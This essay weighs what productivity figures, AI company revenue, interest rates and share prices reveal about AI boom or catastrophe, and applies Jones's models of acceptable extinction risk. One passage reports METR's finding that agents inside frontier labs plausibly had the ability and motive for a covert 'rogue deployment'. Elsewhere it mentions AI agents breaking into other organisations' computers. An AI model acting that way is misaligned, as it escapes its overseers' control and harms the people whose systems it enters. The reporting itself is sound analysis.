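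METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from faster growth in computing power for training. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it. If so, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is close to Christiano's milestone. But his milestone refers to the whole field, and METR studied only one company for about a year, using the kind of task that is easiest to score.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by how much. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details could help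 others go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

Staff using the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, six times the measured increase in the pace of progress. They may have exaggerated, as programmers in earlier studies did, but bottlenecks in the rest of the research could also explain the difference.

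The acceleration was also hard to see from outside. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Anthropic's released models could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of unreleased models rule that out. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the true factor was above two. If published models and company statements can lag behind events inside a laboratory, national productivity figures will lag further.

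METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, though METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes tests of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", running on their own without people knowing. Such a deployment would fall far short of taking over the world, but it could begin before any customer had used the model.

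### What would count as a warning?

AI's economic effect is visible in AI companies' revenue, though not in national productivity. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026 so far. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has grown tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if each company kept growing at the same rate.

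Christiano would expect this kind of signal. In 2021 he predicted that income from coding tools would start small and rise smoothly, and that investment in AI research would eventually reach trillions of dollars. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before a catastrophe, but added that the growth might come too late to help.

Yudkowsky said that 10 per cent growth would be a sign that Christiano was right, if AI had clearly caused it and it wasn't a rebound from a pandemic. For coding tools, he suggested that a smooth rise in income would support Christiano's view and a jumpy one would support his own. When asked what else would support his view before the end of the world, he offered very little. Christiano objected that nobody can claim credit for the predictions of a theory like that. The objection is fair, but it also means that ordinary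 growth is no evidence against Yudkowsky, who predicted it.

Kokotajlo would watch for signs other than a boom: smaller AI failures that people can learn from, widespread alarm, a variety of AI systems, competition between several projects, and a world that has already become strange. In 2026 there were smaller failures (the hacking incidents) and widespread alarm (the calls for a slowdown), while world output grew at an ordinary rate.

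### A worked example

A reader can work out how far "flat productivity", meaning figures that show no clear AI effect, should change their mind. Suppose they consider only three possibilities: AI is an ordinary technology, it causes a boom before it becomes dangerous, or it becomes dangerous inside laboratories before any boom. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Possibility | Chance before looking | Chance of flat productivity if true | Product | Chance after looking |
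|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technology | 60% | 0.9 | 0.540 | 73% |
| Boom before danger | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 | 10% |
| Danger first inside laboratories | 15% | 0.8 | 0.120 | 16% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.735. Flat productivity cuts the chance of a boom before danger by more than half, but leaves the chance of danger arising first inside laboratories almost unchanged. A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* reaches a similar conclusion without numbers, arguing that weak economic effects should make us doubt a gradual takeoff only if it would transform the economy.

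Readers who accept the shared-capability defence would expect dangerous AI to have raised productivity already, so they could lower the 0.8 in the last row to 0.3. The three chances then become 82, 11 and 7 per cent, and calm statistics are reassuring about both dangers. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether 0.8 or 0.3 is closer to the truth.

The 0.3 for a boom may also be too low, because a boom that starts in the 2030s would leave today's figures flat. Raising it to 0.7 and keeping the other numbers in the table changes the chances to 65, 21 and 14 per cent.

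Evidence from inside the laboratories can matter more. Suppose that, whatever the productivity figures show, METR's finding had a 20 per cent chance of appearing if AI is an ordinary technology and a 60 per cent chance under each of the other two possibilities. Multiplying the products in the table by these numbers and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent gives 48, 20 and 32 per cent, so the chance of danger arising first inside laboratories doubles from 16 to 32 per cent. A reader who distrusts a largely redacted study of one company might raise the 20 per cent to 50, and the chance of danger arising first inside laboratories would then rise only to 19 per cent.

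## Do interest rates and share prices count against both boom and doom?

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so the prices they pay are worth comparing with other people's forecasts. According to the investor version of the argument from modest forecasts, long-term interest rates would be far higher than they are if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

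### Why either belief should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, put both stories into one model. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to go without a holiday now in order to save. Someone who expects to be dead by then has even less. If many people thought like this, they would save less and borrow more, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remained. What matters is the real interest rate, the rate left after subtracting inflation. In the simplest version,

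r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, δ (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. The symbol γ (gamma) measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, or how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. Chow and colleagues count δ as part of ρ, but separating the two makes it easier to compare boom with doom. With ρ at 1 per cent and γ at 1, the formula gives these rates:

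| What investors expect | Yearly extinction risk | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no extinction risk | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth, high extinction risk | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Ordinary growth, a 10% risk of extinction over ten years | about 1% | 2% | about 4% |

Economists usually put γ somewhere between 0.5 and 5. Even at 0.5, explosive growth implies a real rate of 16 per cent.

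Actual rates are far below that. At the end of 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded a little under 2 per cent. Borrowing costs rose in 2026 during an oil shock linked to the war in Iran, according to a Reuters columnist, but real yields would have had to quadruple to reach even 8 per cent.

### What a one in ten chance would do

The table's second and third rows describe investors who are sure of explosive growth or of a high extinction risk. Most people who take either story seriously are less sure, so it matters how far a smaller probability would move the rate.

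A bond that pays $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in ten years is nearly worthless if growth is explosive or humanity goes extinct. With explosive growth, its owner will be almost fourteen times as rich by then, so the money will be worth about a fourteenth as much to him as it would today. If humanity is extinct, it will be worth nothing. Investors will therefore pay less for the bond the more likely they think either outcome is. With γ at 1, a 10 per cent chance of a boom lasting the whole decade raises the ten-year interest rate by about 1 percentage point, and so does a 10 per cent chance of extinction within the decade. At 50 per cent, either would raise it by roughly 7 points.

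Rates of about 2 per cent are thus good evidence that investors as a group don't think a boom or extinction is as likely as not. They are poor evidence about whether investors see a one-in-ten chance, which would change rates by only about a point. A change that small is hard to detect, because the formula's rate for ordinary times, 3 per cent, is already a point above the actual yield.

### Do real rates follow expected growth?

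The argument fails if growth expectations don't affect interest rates in practice, and earlier studies had found only a weak link. Chow and colleagues thought measurement problems explained the weak link. Most bonds pay a fixed sum of money, so researchers had to subtract an estimate of future inflation, usually based on past inflation, from the interest rate. These estimates are poor when inflation is changing fast.

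They used inflation-linked bonds instead, whose yields are already real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. They also combined ordinary bond yields with professional forecasts from 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher where forecasters expected more growth and rose when forecasters became more optimistic. To better test whether expected growth raises rates, they looked at bursts of valuable patents, which raise expected growth for reasons largely unrelated to interest rates, and found that rates rose then too.

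The 1990s fit the pattern. Real rates rose during the computer boom, according to the economics writer Matthew C. Klein, and they started from a higher level than today's.

This is decent evidence, but it covers only growth rates that countries have had. Nobody has observed a bond market whose investors expected 30 per cent growth or extinction, so for those cases the argument depends on theory.

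Chow and colleagues list several exceptions to the theory. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', a boom that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. If AI keeps producing new things worth buying, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich people become. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, makes the related objection that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

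Uncertainty can also lower the rate, because people save more when they don't know whether AI will make them rich or leave them unemployed. To account for this, the formula subtracts half of γ² times the variance of growth. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in yearly growth, the rate falls by 2 percentage points.

The exceptions for envy and new products apply only to the boom. The risk of extinction raises real rates in every model Chow and colleagues examine, as long as bond traders see it coming. So low rates are clearer evidence that investors don't expect extinction than that they don't expect a boom.

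### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) tried to isolate AI's effect by tracking US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each major model release to 30 trading days after it. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such a model.

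If AI progress made investors expect a boom or a catastrophe, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the change in yields around them. For ten-year bonds and a window of 15 trading days on each side, the random dates almost never produced a change as large. The evidence for the longer window is weaker, and it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of bonds tested.

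They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of a general AI system moved closer at the time of 17 releases and further away at the time of 13. Yields fell clearly only when the date moved closer. So investors seem to have wanted safe bonds more when general AI looked nearer, which is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts.

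The economists were surprised themselves. OMFIF's *MIT economists surprised by bond market reaction to AI* (2026) quotes them as "very, very surprised".

Taken literally, the simple model says that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points, where extreme means either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points. To come down by that much, investors must have started with a chance of at least 2.9 per cent a year, or about one in four over a decade, at a time when most of them had never used a chatbot. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi also think the model's assumptions are implausible. They discuss three other explanations:

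- AI may move wealth towards people who own shares. Those who hold safe bonds, and live mainly on wages, would then expect to be poorer and would save more. The economist Caleb Maresca proposed this in 2026.
- Gains from AI may go mostly to the rich, who save a larger share of what they have. Their savings push interest rates down. Ricardo Caballero built a model of this kind.
- Faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so its bonds would be safer and investors would accept a lower yield. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

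The last explanation has some evidence against it, since the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases. But if any of the three is right, yields can fall while investors expect more growth, so low rates don't show that investors have ruled out a boom. Maresca's own work shows how unsettled the theory is. A year earlier, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modeled people competing for wealth before AI arrives, because the wealthy will end up controlling most of the AI workers. In that model, expecting powerful AI raises interest rates substantially.

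People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same pattern. When the first version of the study appeared, covering only releases from 2023 and 2024, a Marginal Revolution post that borrowed its title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about chatbots wouldn't otherwise move the price of government debt. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates both readings. He finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

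In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate r*, the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, once temporary disturbances have passed. They find that it has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. A one in ten chance of boom or doom would produce a rise of that size, so AI is an obvious possible cause.

Christensen and Rudebusch found that r* fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, depending on how they estimated it, over three-day windows around 26 AI releases up to September 2025. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the overall rise in r*, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. They call the rise a puzzle. Most of their release dates are the same as those of Andrews and Farboodi, so their result doesn't independently confirm that yields fall on AI news. And if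 investors changed their minds gradually, while reading about AI or using it at work, three-day windows would miss the effect.

Their four estimates of r* also differ from one another by about a percentage point. Even if investors gave boom or doom a one in ten chance, economists could not confirm it from the level of r*.

Other forces also make interest rates hard to interpret. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*, US inflation reached 3.8 per cent in spring 2026, while the Federal Reserve's rate was between 3.5 and 3.75 per cent. The Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend $7.6 trillion on AI over five years. Borrowing that much can raise interest rates whether or not the data centres prove useful. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, expects AI to hold down inflation and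 so allow lower rates, while Michael Barr, one of its governors, has slightly raised his estimate of the long-run rate because of higher productivity. Since central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates, it is risky to infer investors' beliefs about AI from the size of its effect on them.

### Why share prices seem to disagree

Share prices appear to contradict the bonds, because the weight of a few technology companies in the S&P 500 looks like a bet on a boom. But shares respond to boom and doom in a more complicated way than bonds do. A standard rule of thumb is

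share price = yearly payout ÷ (required return − growth of payouts)

If investors require 7 per cent a year and expect payouts to grow by 3 per cent, a share is worth 25 times its yearly payout. Suppose they now expect 4 per cent growth from AI companies and nothing unusual from the rest of the economy. Those companies' shares are then worth 33 times the payout, a third more than before. High prices for a few companies therefore require only a modest improvement in their prospects, which could come at the expense of their competitors or employees.

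A boom in the whole economy might raise share prices less. If all payouts grew by 31 per cent a year instead of 3, the interest rate formula with γ at 1 would raise the required return by 28 percentage points, from 7 to 35 per cent. The required return would still exceed growth by 4 points, so shares would still be worth 25 times the payout. Share prices would fall if γ were above 1 and rise if it were below 1, which is why Chow and colleagues prefer bonds as a gauge.

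The risk of extinction lowers share prices in this calculation, but not by much at the odds people usually discuss. A risk of 1 per cent a year raises the required return to 8 per cent and cuts the price from 25 to 20 times the payout. One extra percentage point of expected payout growth exactly offsets that fall, so an investor could agree with Hubinger about extinction and still pay full price for Nvidia shares.

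Andrews and Farboodi checked the S&P 500 and Nvidia around the release dates of AI models and found that they behaved much as they did around random dates. Nvidia's share price depends on how many chips its customers buy, and investors can learn about that without waiting for a new model. High share prices can coexist with low interest rates in Caballero's model, because the savings of people who got rich from AI keep rates low, and low rates support high share prices.

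### Betting on the end of the world

In 2026 Tyler Cowen challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could use. His reasoning has some appeal. People who are confident that disaster is coming should be able to name a mispriced asset, and if they can't, or won't trade it, perhaps they aren't so confident.

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) replied in September that people worried about AI had been giving investment advice for years, most of it optimistic. He followed their advice to buy Nvidia, but not their advice to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in shares. Some recommend options that pay out only if the whole stock market rises sharply. Their view, as he describes it, is that AI will become enormously powerful and that this carries a real chance of extinction. Only the claim about power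 matters much to an investor. For investors, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

The $1,000 bond example shows why Yglesias is right about the investments. A share is worth something to its owner only if he is alive to spend the money, so when he decides what to buy, he can ignore the futures in which everyone is dead. In the remaining futures, he may expect much the same as an optimist does. The profit on Nvidia therefore supports the claim that AI is powerful, but is not evidence about whether it is dangerous. Yglesias concedes that it is "a little embarrassing" for worried people that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism. People who expect serious but survivable disasters, such as a long power cut caused by hackers, could offer Cowen more, because they could bet on those disasters and collect their winnings.

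Cowen's own forecast would be no easier to detect in bond prices. In a talk described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expected AI to raise growth from about 2 to about 2.5 per cent. With γ at 1, that adds half a percentage point to interest rates.

Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will end. Chow and colleagues answer that their argument only requires people to spend more while they can. That is correct, but the change in behaviour would be small at moderate odds. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years still sees a 90 per cent chance of needing a pension, and so still has reason to save.

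Investors may also be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish allowed for this when they first made the argument, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Since real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they wrote, either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets are underestimating it, investors could profit by betting against long-term bonds. When the real yield on a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises from 2 to 4 per cent, its price falls by about 32 per cent.

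But the profit arrives only if other investors change their minds in time. Someone who correctly predicts a catastrophe in 2035 earns nothing if the market stays calm until the day before, and may pay heavily to keep the bet open. The few investors who hold such views also can't move the price of US government debt on their own, because others will buy what they sell. Both problems weaken the usual reason for trusting markets, which is that people who know better trade until the price is right. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

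Investors have missed large events before. The S&P 500 reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost four weeks after China had sealed off Wuhan, and then lost about a third of its value in less than five weeks. Markets caught up quickly, and investors have now had nearly four years to think about chatbots. But investors in 2020 had seen epidemics before and could watch cases rise. A loss of control over AI might not come with similar warnings.

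### What investors are in a position to know

Even if we knew exactly what investors believed, their beliefs would be evidence only to the extent that investors know the subject. They know a good deal about the prospects for a boom, because they see which companies are paying for AI, how fast sales are growing and what a data centre costs, and those who judge this well get richer. They seem to doubt that growth will soon reach 30 per cent a year. That doubt deserves some weight, though less than it would if economists agreed on how bonds should respond to AI.

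Investors have no such advantage in judging the risk of extinction. Company accounts don't show whether a future system can be kept under control, and fund managers aren't rewarded for estimating the probability of human extinction correctly. Low real rates are a fairly clear sign that investors don't expect extinction soon, but their opinion on this question is little more reliable than anyone else's. Bond prices give a reader who shares Hubinger's estimate hardly any reason to lower it, because real rates would be only about a percentage point higher if all investors agreed with him than if they all ignored the risk.

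## If the gains are modest, how much risk is worth taking?

Low forecasts can be a reason for more caution, because a risk is harder to justify when the gains from taking it are small. People who use these forecasts to dismiss the doom story treat them only as reassuring.

### Hoel's bad trade

Erik Hoel argued this in July 2024, in the essay in The Intrinsic Perspective that prompted the comment about shared capability. He accepts all the bearish evidence. The Economist had just reported almost no trace of AI in national productivity figures. Goldman Sachs had built an index of companies it expected to gain most from using AI, such as Walmart and the tax preparer H&R Block, but their shares had done no better than the rest of the market since the end of 2022. Hoel thinks this is because AI learns best where data is plentiful, and whatever people already produce in huge quantities, such as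 internet commentary, tends to be cheap.

He concludes that, as long as the economic benefits fail to appear, humanity is accepting "increasing existential risk in exchange for minimal upside". He thinks a rival as intelligent as humans would be dangerous because humans dominate the planet through their intelligence. He doesn't commit to a particular scenario and thinks the trouble could be a century away. He also conceded that chatbots had so far been easy to control but said that AI agents would be the real test, and two years later some agents were breaking into other organisations' computers.

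Hoel's comparison is lopsided because he counts dangers over a century but gains only up to the middle of 2024. By the same method, electricity would not have seemed worth the risk in 1885. A fair comparison would count gains and risks over the same period of use.

### Jones's model

Charles Jones, the economist who expects weak links to slow any boom, models this comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his model, society decides only how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. If humanity survives, it keeps the higher living standard permanently.

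The model also requires a value for the life people would lose. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. Jones therefore sets v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, at 6.

In the simplest version, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being however rich people already are. Economists call this log utility, and it corresponds to a γ of 1 in the interest rate formula. The quantity to maximise is then

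expected value = e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

where T is the number of years of use, e^(−δT) is the chance that humanity survives them, and v + gT is what a year of life is worth afterwards. Another year of use adds g to that value, but puts the whole of v + gT at risk with probability δ. It pays to continue until the gain equals the expected loss:

g = δ × (v + gT), so T = 1/δ − v/g

In Jones's example, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The best length of use is 1/0.01 − 6/0.10, or 40 years. By then people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, but there is a one in three chance that everyone has died. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never switch the AI on. The same is true if the risk stays at 1 per cent but growth is only 2 per cent a year, because the formula then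 gives 100 − 300.

Jones says the two risk figures are "completely made up". The example is still useful because it shows how sensitive the answer is to the risk, which only has to double for the answer to fall from forty years of use to none.

### What a modest gain would justify

Using AI at all is worthwhile only if T is above zero, which means that

δ < g ÷ v

Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years comes to 0.066 percentage points a year. Dividing by 6 gives a yearly risk of 0.011 per cent, or about 1 in 9,000. Under the model, AI is not worth using if the risk is higher than that.

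The table applies the same rule to other forecasts, treating each as extra growth in consumption. The last column gives the highest total risk worth accepting for ten years of use.

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Highest yearly risk worth taking | Highest risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.066 | about 1 in 9,000 | 0.11% |
| CBO | 0.1 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.17% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | about 1 in 900 | 1.1% |
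| Goldman Sachs, after wide adoption | 1.5 | 1 in 400 | 2.4% |
| Jones's example | 10 | 1 in 60 | 14% |

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is at least ninety times the risk that Acemoglu's gain would justify and about four times the risk that Goldman's would. Only growth on the scale of Jones's example could make such a risk worth taking, and then only barely.

Using Acemoglu's GDP forecast instead of his TFP forecast would raise the limit to at most about 1 in 4,000 a year. But the extra GDP doesn't make consumers better off, so the TFP figure fits Jones's model better.

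People with less money would accept more risk for the same growth, because an extra dollar matters more to them. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption, and would accept 2.4 times the risk that the average American would. Jones expects rich people to be much less willing to gamble. Yet a single decision about AI exposes everyone to the same chance of extinction, including people in countries that might gain almost nothing from it.

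### Why enormous gains change less than expected

If the value of an extra dollar falls faster as people get richer than it does in the log case, even a boom adds little tolerance for risk. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent and growth of 10 per cent, Jones finds that raising γ from 1 (the log case) to 2 cuts the best length of use from 40 years to 4.5, and the total risk from 33 per cent to 4 per cent. With γ at 3, the figures are 2.4 years and 2 per cent.

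The reason is that for any γ above 1, well-being has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, it is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

Life today scores 6, and infinite wealth would score 7. Someone with these preferences would risk losing 6 to gain 1 only if the odds were very good. The bet is even less attractive if people can expect to get richer without AI. In Jones's fuller model, where the economy grows at 2 per cent a year anyway and AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 7.1 per cent with γ at 2, and 2.6 per cent with γ at 3.

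The choice of γ hardly matters for Acemoglu's small gain, where the ten-year limit is 0.11 per cent whether γ is 1 or 2. For the 10-point gain in the last row of the table, raising γ from 1 to 2 lowers the limit from 14 to 9.5 per cent. The case for caution therefore depends less on assumptions about human preferences when the gains are modest.

### Longer lives

Jones's most important exception is medicine. If AI helps people live longer, that benefit is measured in the same units as the risk of extinction and doesn't lose value as people get richer. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent and also halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The highest acceptable one-time risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent if γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent if γ is 3.

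Much smaller medical gains would matter too. In the simple model, a fall in the ordinary death rate offsets an equal rise in the yearly risk of extinction. Lowering the death rate from 1 to 0.99 per cent would save about 34,000 lives a year in a country the size of the United States. It would also justify an extra extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, nearly as much as Acemoglu's productivity gain would. His forecast leaves out scientific advances, so the limit of 1 in 9,000 excludes the benefit that could raise it most. Anyone who uses his figure to argue for caution must also assume, as he does, that AI won't speed up medicine much within the decade.

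Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from about 30 to 91 per cent. This second result depends on adding up the longer lives of generation after generation at almost full value, and is a good reason not to treat the model's output as advice.

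### Where the model falls short

Jones counts a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is much worse, because it also ends everything that later generations would have done. Allowing for that would lower every limit in the table.

His model also has no way to make AI safer. Society could delay an AI and use the time to reduce its risks, which might be better than either using it now or giving it up. The model also assumes that somebody can decide for everyone, but several companies and governments are deciding separately, and each gets its own share of the profit and bears a much smaller share of the harm.

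Another difficulty is that economists infer the $10 million value of a life mainly from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers accept for a slightly more dangerous job. Nobody knows whether the figure still makes sense for human extinction.

The best objection to Hoel is in Jones's introduction and resembles the shared-capability defence. Jones writes that the gains and the risk are correlated, because AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the most likely to threaten extinction. If output barely rises because AI is weak, the gains and the risk both shrink, and a modest forecast adds little to the case for caution. Hoel's trade is bad when laboratories already have very capable systems but the gains are small for some other reason, such as slow adoption by firms. For the same reason, each row of the table is useful only to someone who has estimated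 the risk separately. Combining Hubinger's risk with Acemoglu's gain, which come from different pictures of the future, could produce a scenario that neither man believes in.

### Paying to reduce the risk

Whether to use AI is a cruder question than how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in reduced economic activity to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

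The value of life gives a more direct estimate. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones adds that the right amount to spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his full model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people today place no value on future generations.

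Ignoring interest, spending 1 per cent of GDP a year for twenty years adds up to a fifth of a year's GDP, or a little under $20,000 per American. At $10 million a life, that pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points. The weakest part of the case is probably whether anybody knows how to buy such a reduction. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has two disasters in mind: someone using AI to make a virus that kills everyone, and a superintelligent AI that wipes people out, perhaps without malice. Better disease surveillance would help against the virus, but it is much less clear what spending would help against the superintelligence.

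This calculation doesn't use a growth forecast, so people who expect a boom and people who expect almost nothing from AI should be willing to pay the same to avoid a given risk. But the forecast does affect whether AI is worth having once society has paid to make it safer. On Acemoglu's figures, spending 1 per cent of GDP on safety would exceed what AI adds to productivity even at the end of the decade. A government that believed both Acemoglu and Jones might prefer to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built, if it could.

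### If the risk is zero

None of this will persuade a reader who thinks AI cannot cause extinction. If δ is zero, any gain is worth having and there is never a reason to stop. Hoel and Jones work out what follows if there is a risk, so their arguments can't be used to show that there is one.

But merely thinking the risk is low isn't enough to justify accepting AI. On Acemoglu's forecast, a reader should accept it only if they put the chance of extinction over ten years below about 1 in 900. A critic who put it at 1 in 100 would generally count as dismissing the doom story, but should still turn AI down.

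The critic could answer that nobody can tell a one-in-a-hundred chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance for an event that has never happened, and that people could block almost any invention with guesses like these. That is a fair objection to using Jones's model to set policy, but it applies equally to the critic's confidence that the risk is small enough to ignore.

A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas shows how economists can pass over this question. In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Wynne and Derr plot American GDP per head from 1870 to 2024 and several possible paths to 2050. On their preferred path, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, which leaves people a few thousand dollars a year better off in 2050. On another, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. On a third, "GDP goes to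 zero", as Thornhill puts it in *Who's right about AI*, because malevolent machines drive humanity extinct.

Wynne and Derr write that there is little empirical evidence to justify putting much weight on either extreme. That is reasonable for a forecast of living standards, but it isn't precise enough for a decision about risk. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for ten years would make people about 3 per cent richer. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that gain justifies at most about a 1 in 200 chance of extinction. A 1 in 100 chance would be twice that limit, even though it would hardly count as "much weight".

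### What cautious forecasters have signed

Despite his low forecast, Acemoglu is listed as a signatory of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the United Nations in September 2025. It warns that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. It asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The organisers' examples include launching nuclear weapons and copying itself without human permission, though they don't ask signatories to endorse any particular ban.

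Acemoglu's signature shows that a person can forecast a gain of about one per cent and still want an international agreement with strong enforcement. It doesn't show how likely he thinks catastrophe is. The call never mentions extinction, and it attributes the warning about losing control of AI to "many experts", so someone could sign without sharing that concern.

In July 2026 he signed a statement that seems harder to reconcile with his forecast. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the press release that announced it, lists more than 200 signatories, 16 of them Nobel laureates. Two days later Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported almost 2,000 signatories, including Tyler Cowen. The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial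 Revolution did, in far less time.

The statement doesn't contradict Acemoglu's forecast, because the forecast is his best guess and the statement uses "may" and "could" to describe what might happen instead. In the same week, he told Cowen that he would raise his estimates only a little. The statement is also about economics. The one risk it names is "large-scale job displacement", and the one benefit is "major gains in living standards". It doesn't mention deaths or loss of control of AI, so critics of the doom story can sign it without changing their minds.

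Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* quotes the New York Times describing Acemoglu as a past AI sceptic, and the organiser Erik Brynjolfsson saying that there has been "a notable change in the profession". Acemoglu explained his signature differently in remarks quoted in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He said that he couldn't have signed the first version and helped revise it. He agreed most with the ending, which calls for leaders to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans", as he had been arguing for more than a decade. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who writes Noahpinion, guesses that the line about steering was the change that persuaded Acemoglu to sign, though Acemoglu doesn't say which words were his.

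He mainly objects to the direction of the technology. Axios quotes him calling the industry's pursuit of AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". He also has little patience with alarm for its own sake, and told Lichtenberg in August that giving in to fear is the worst response at the moment.

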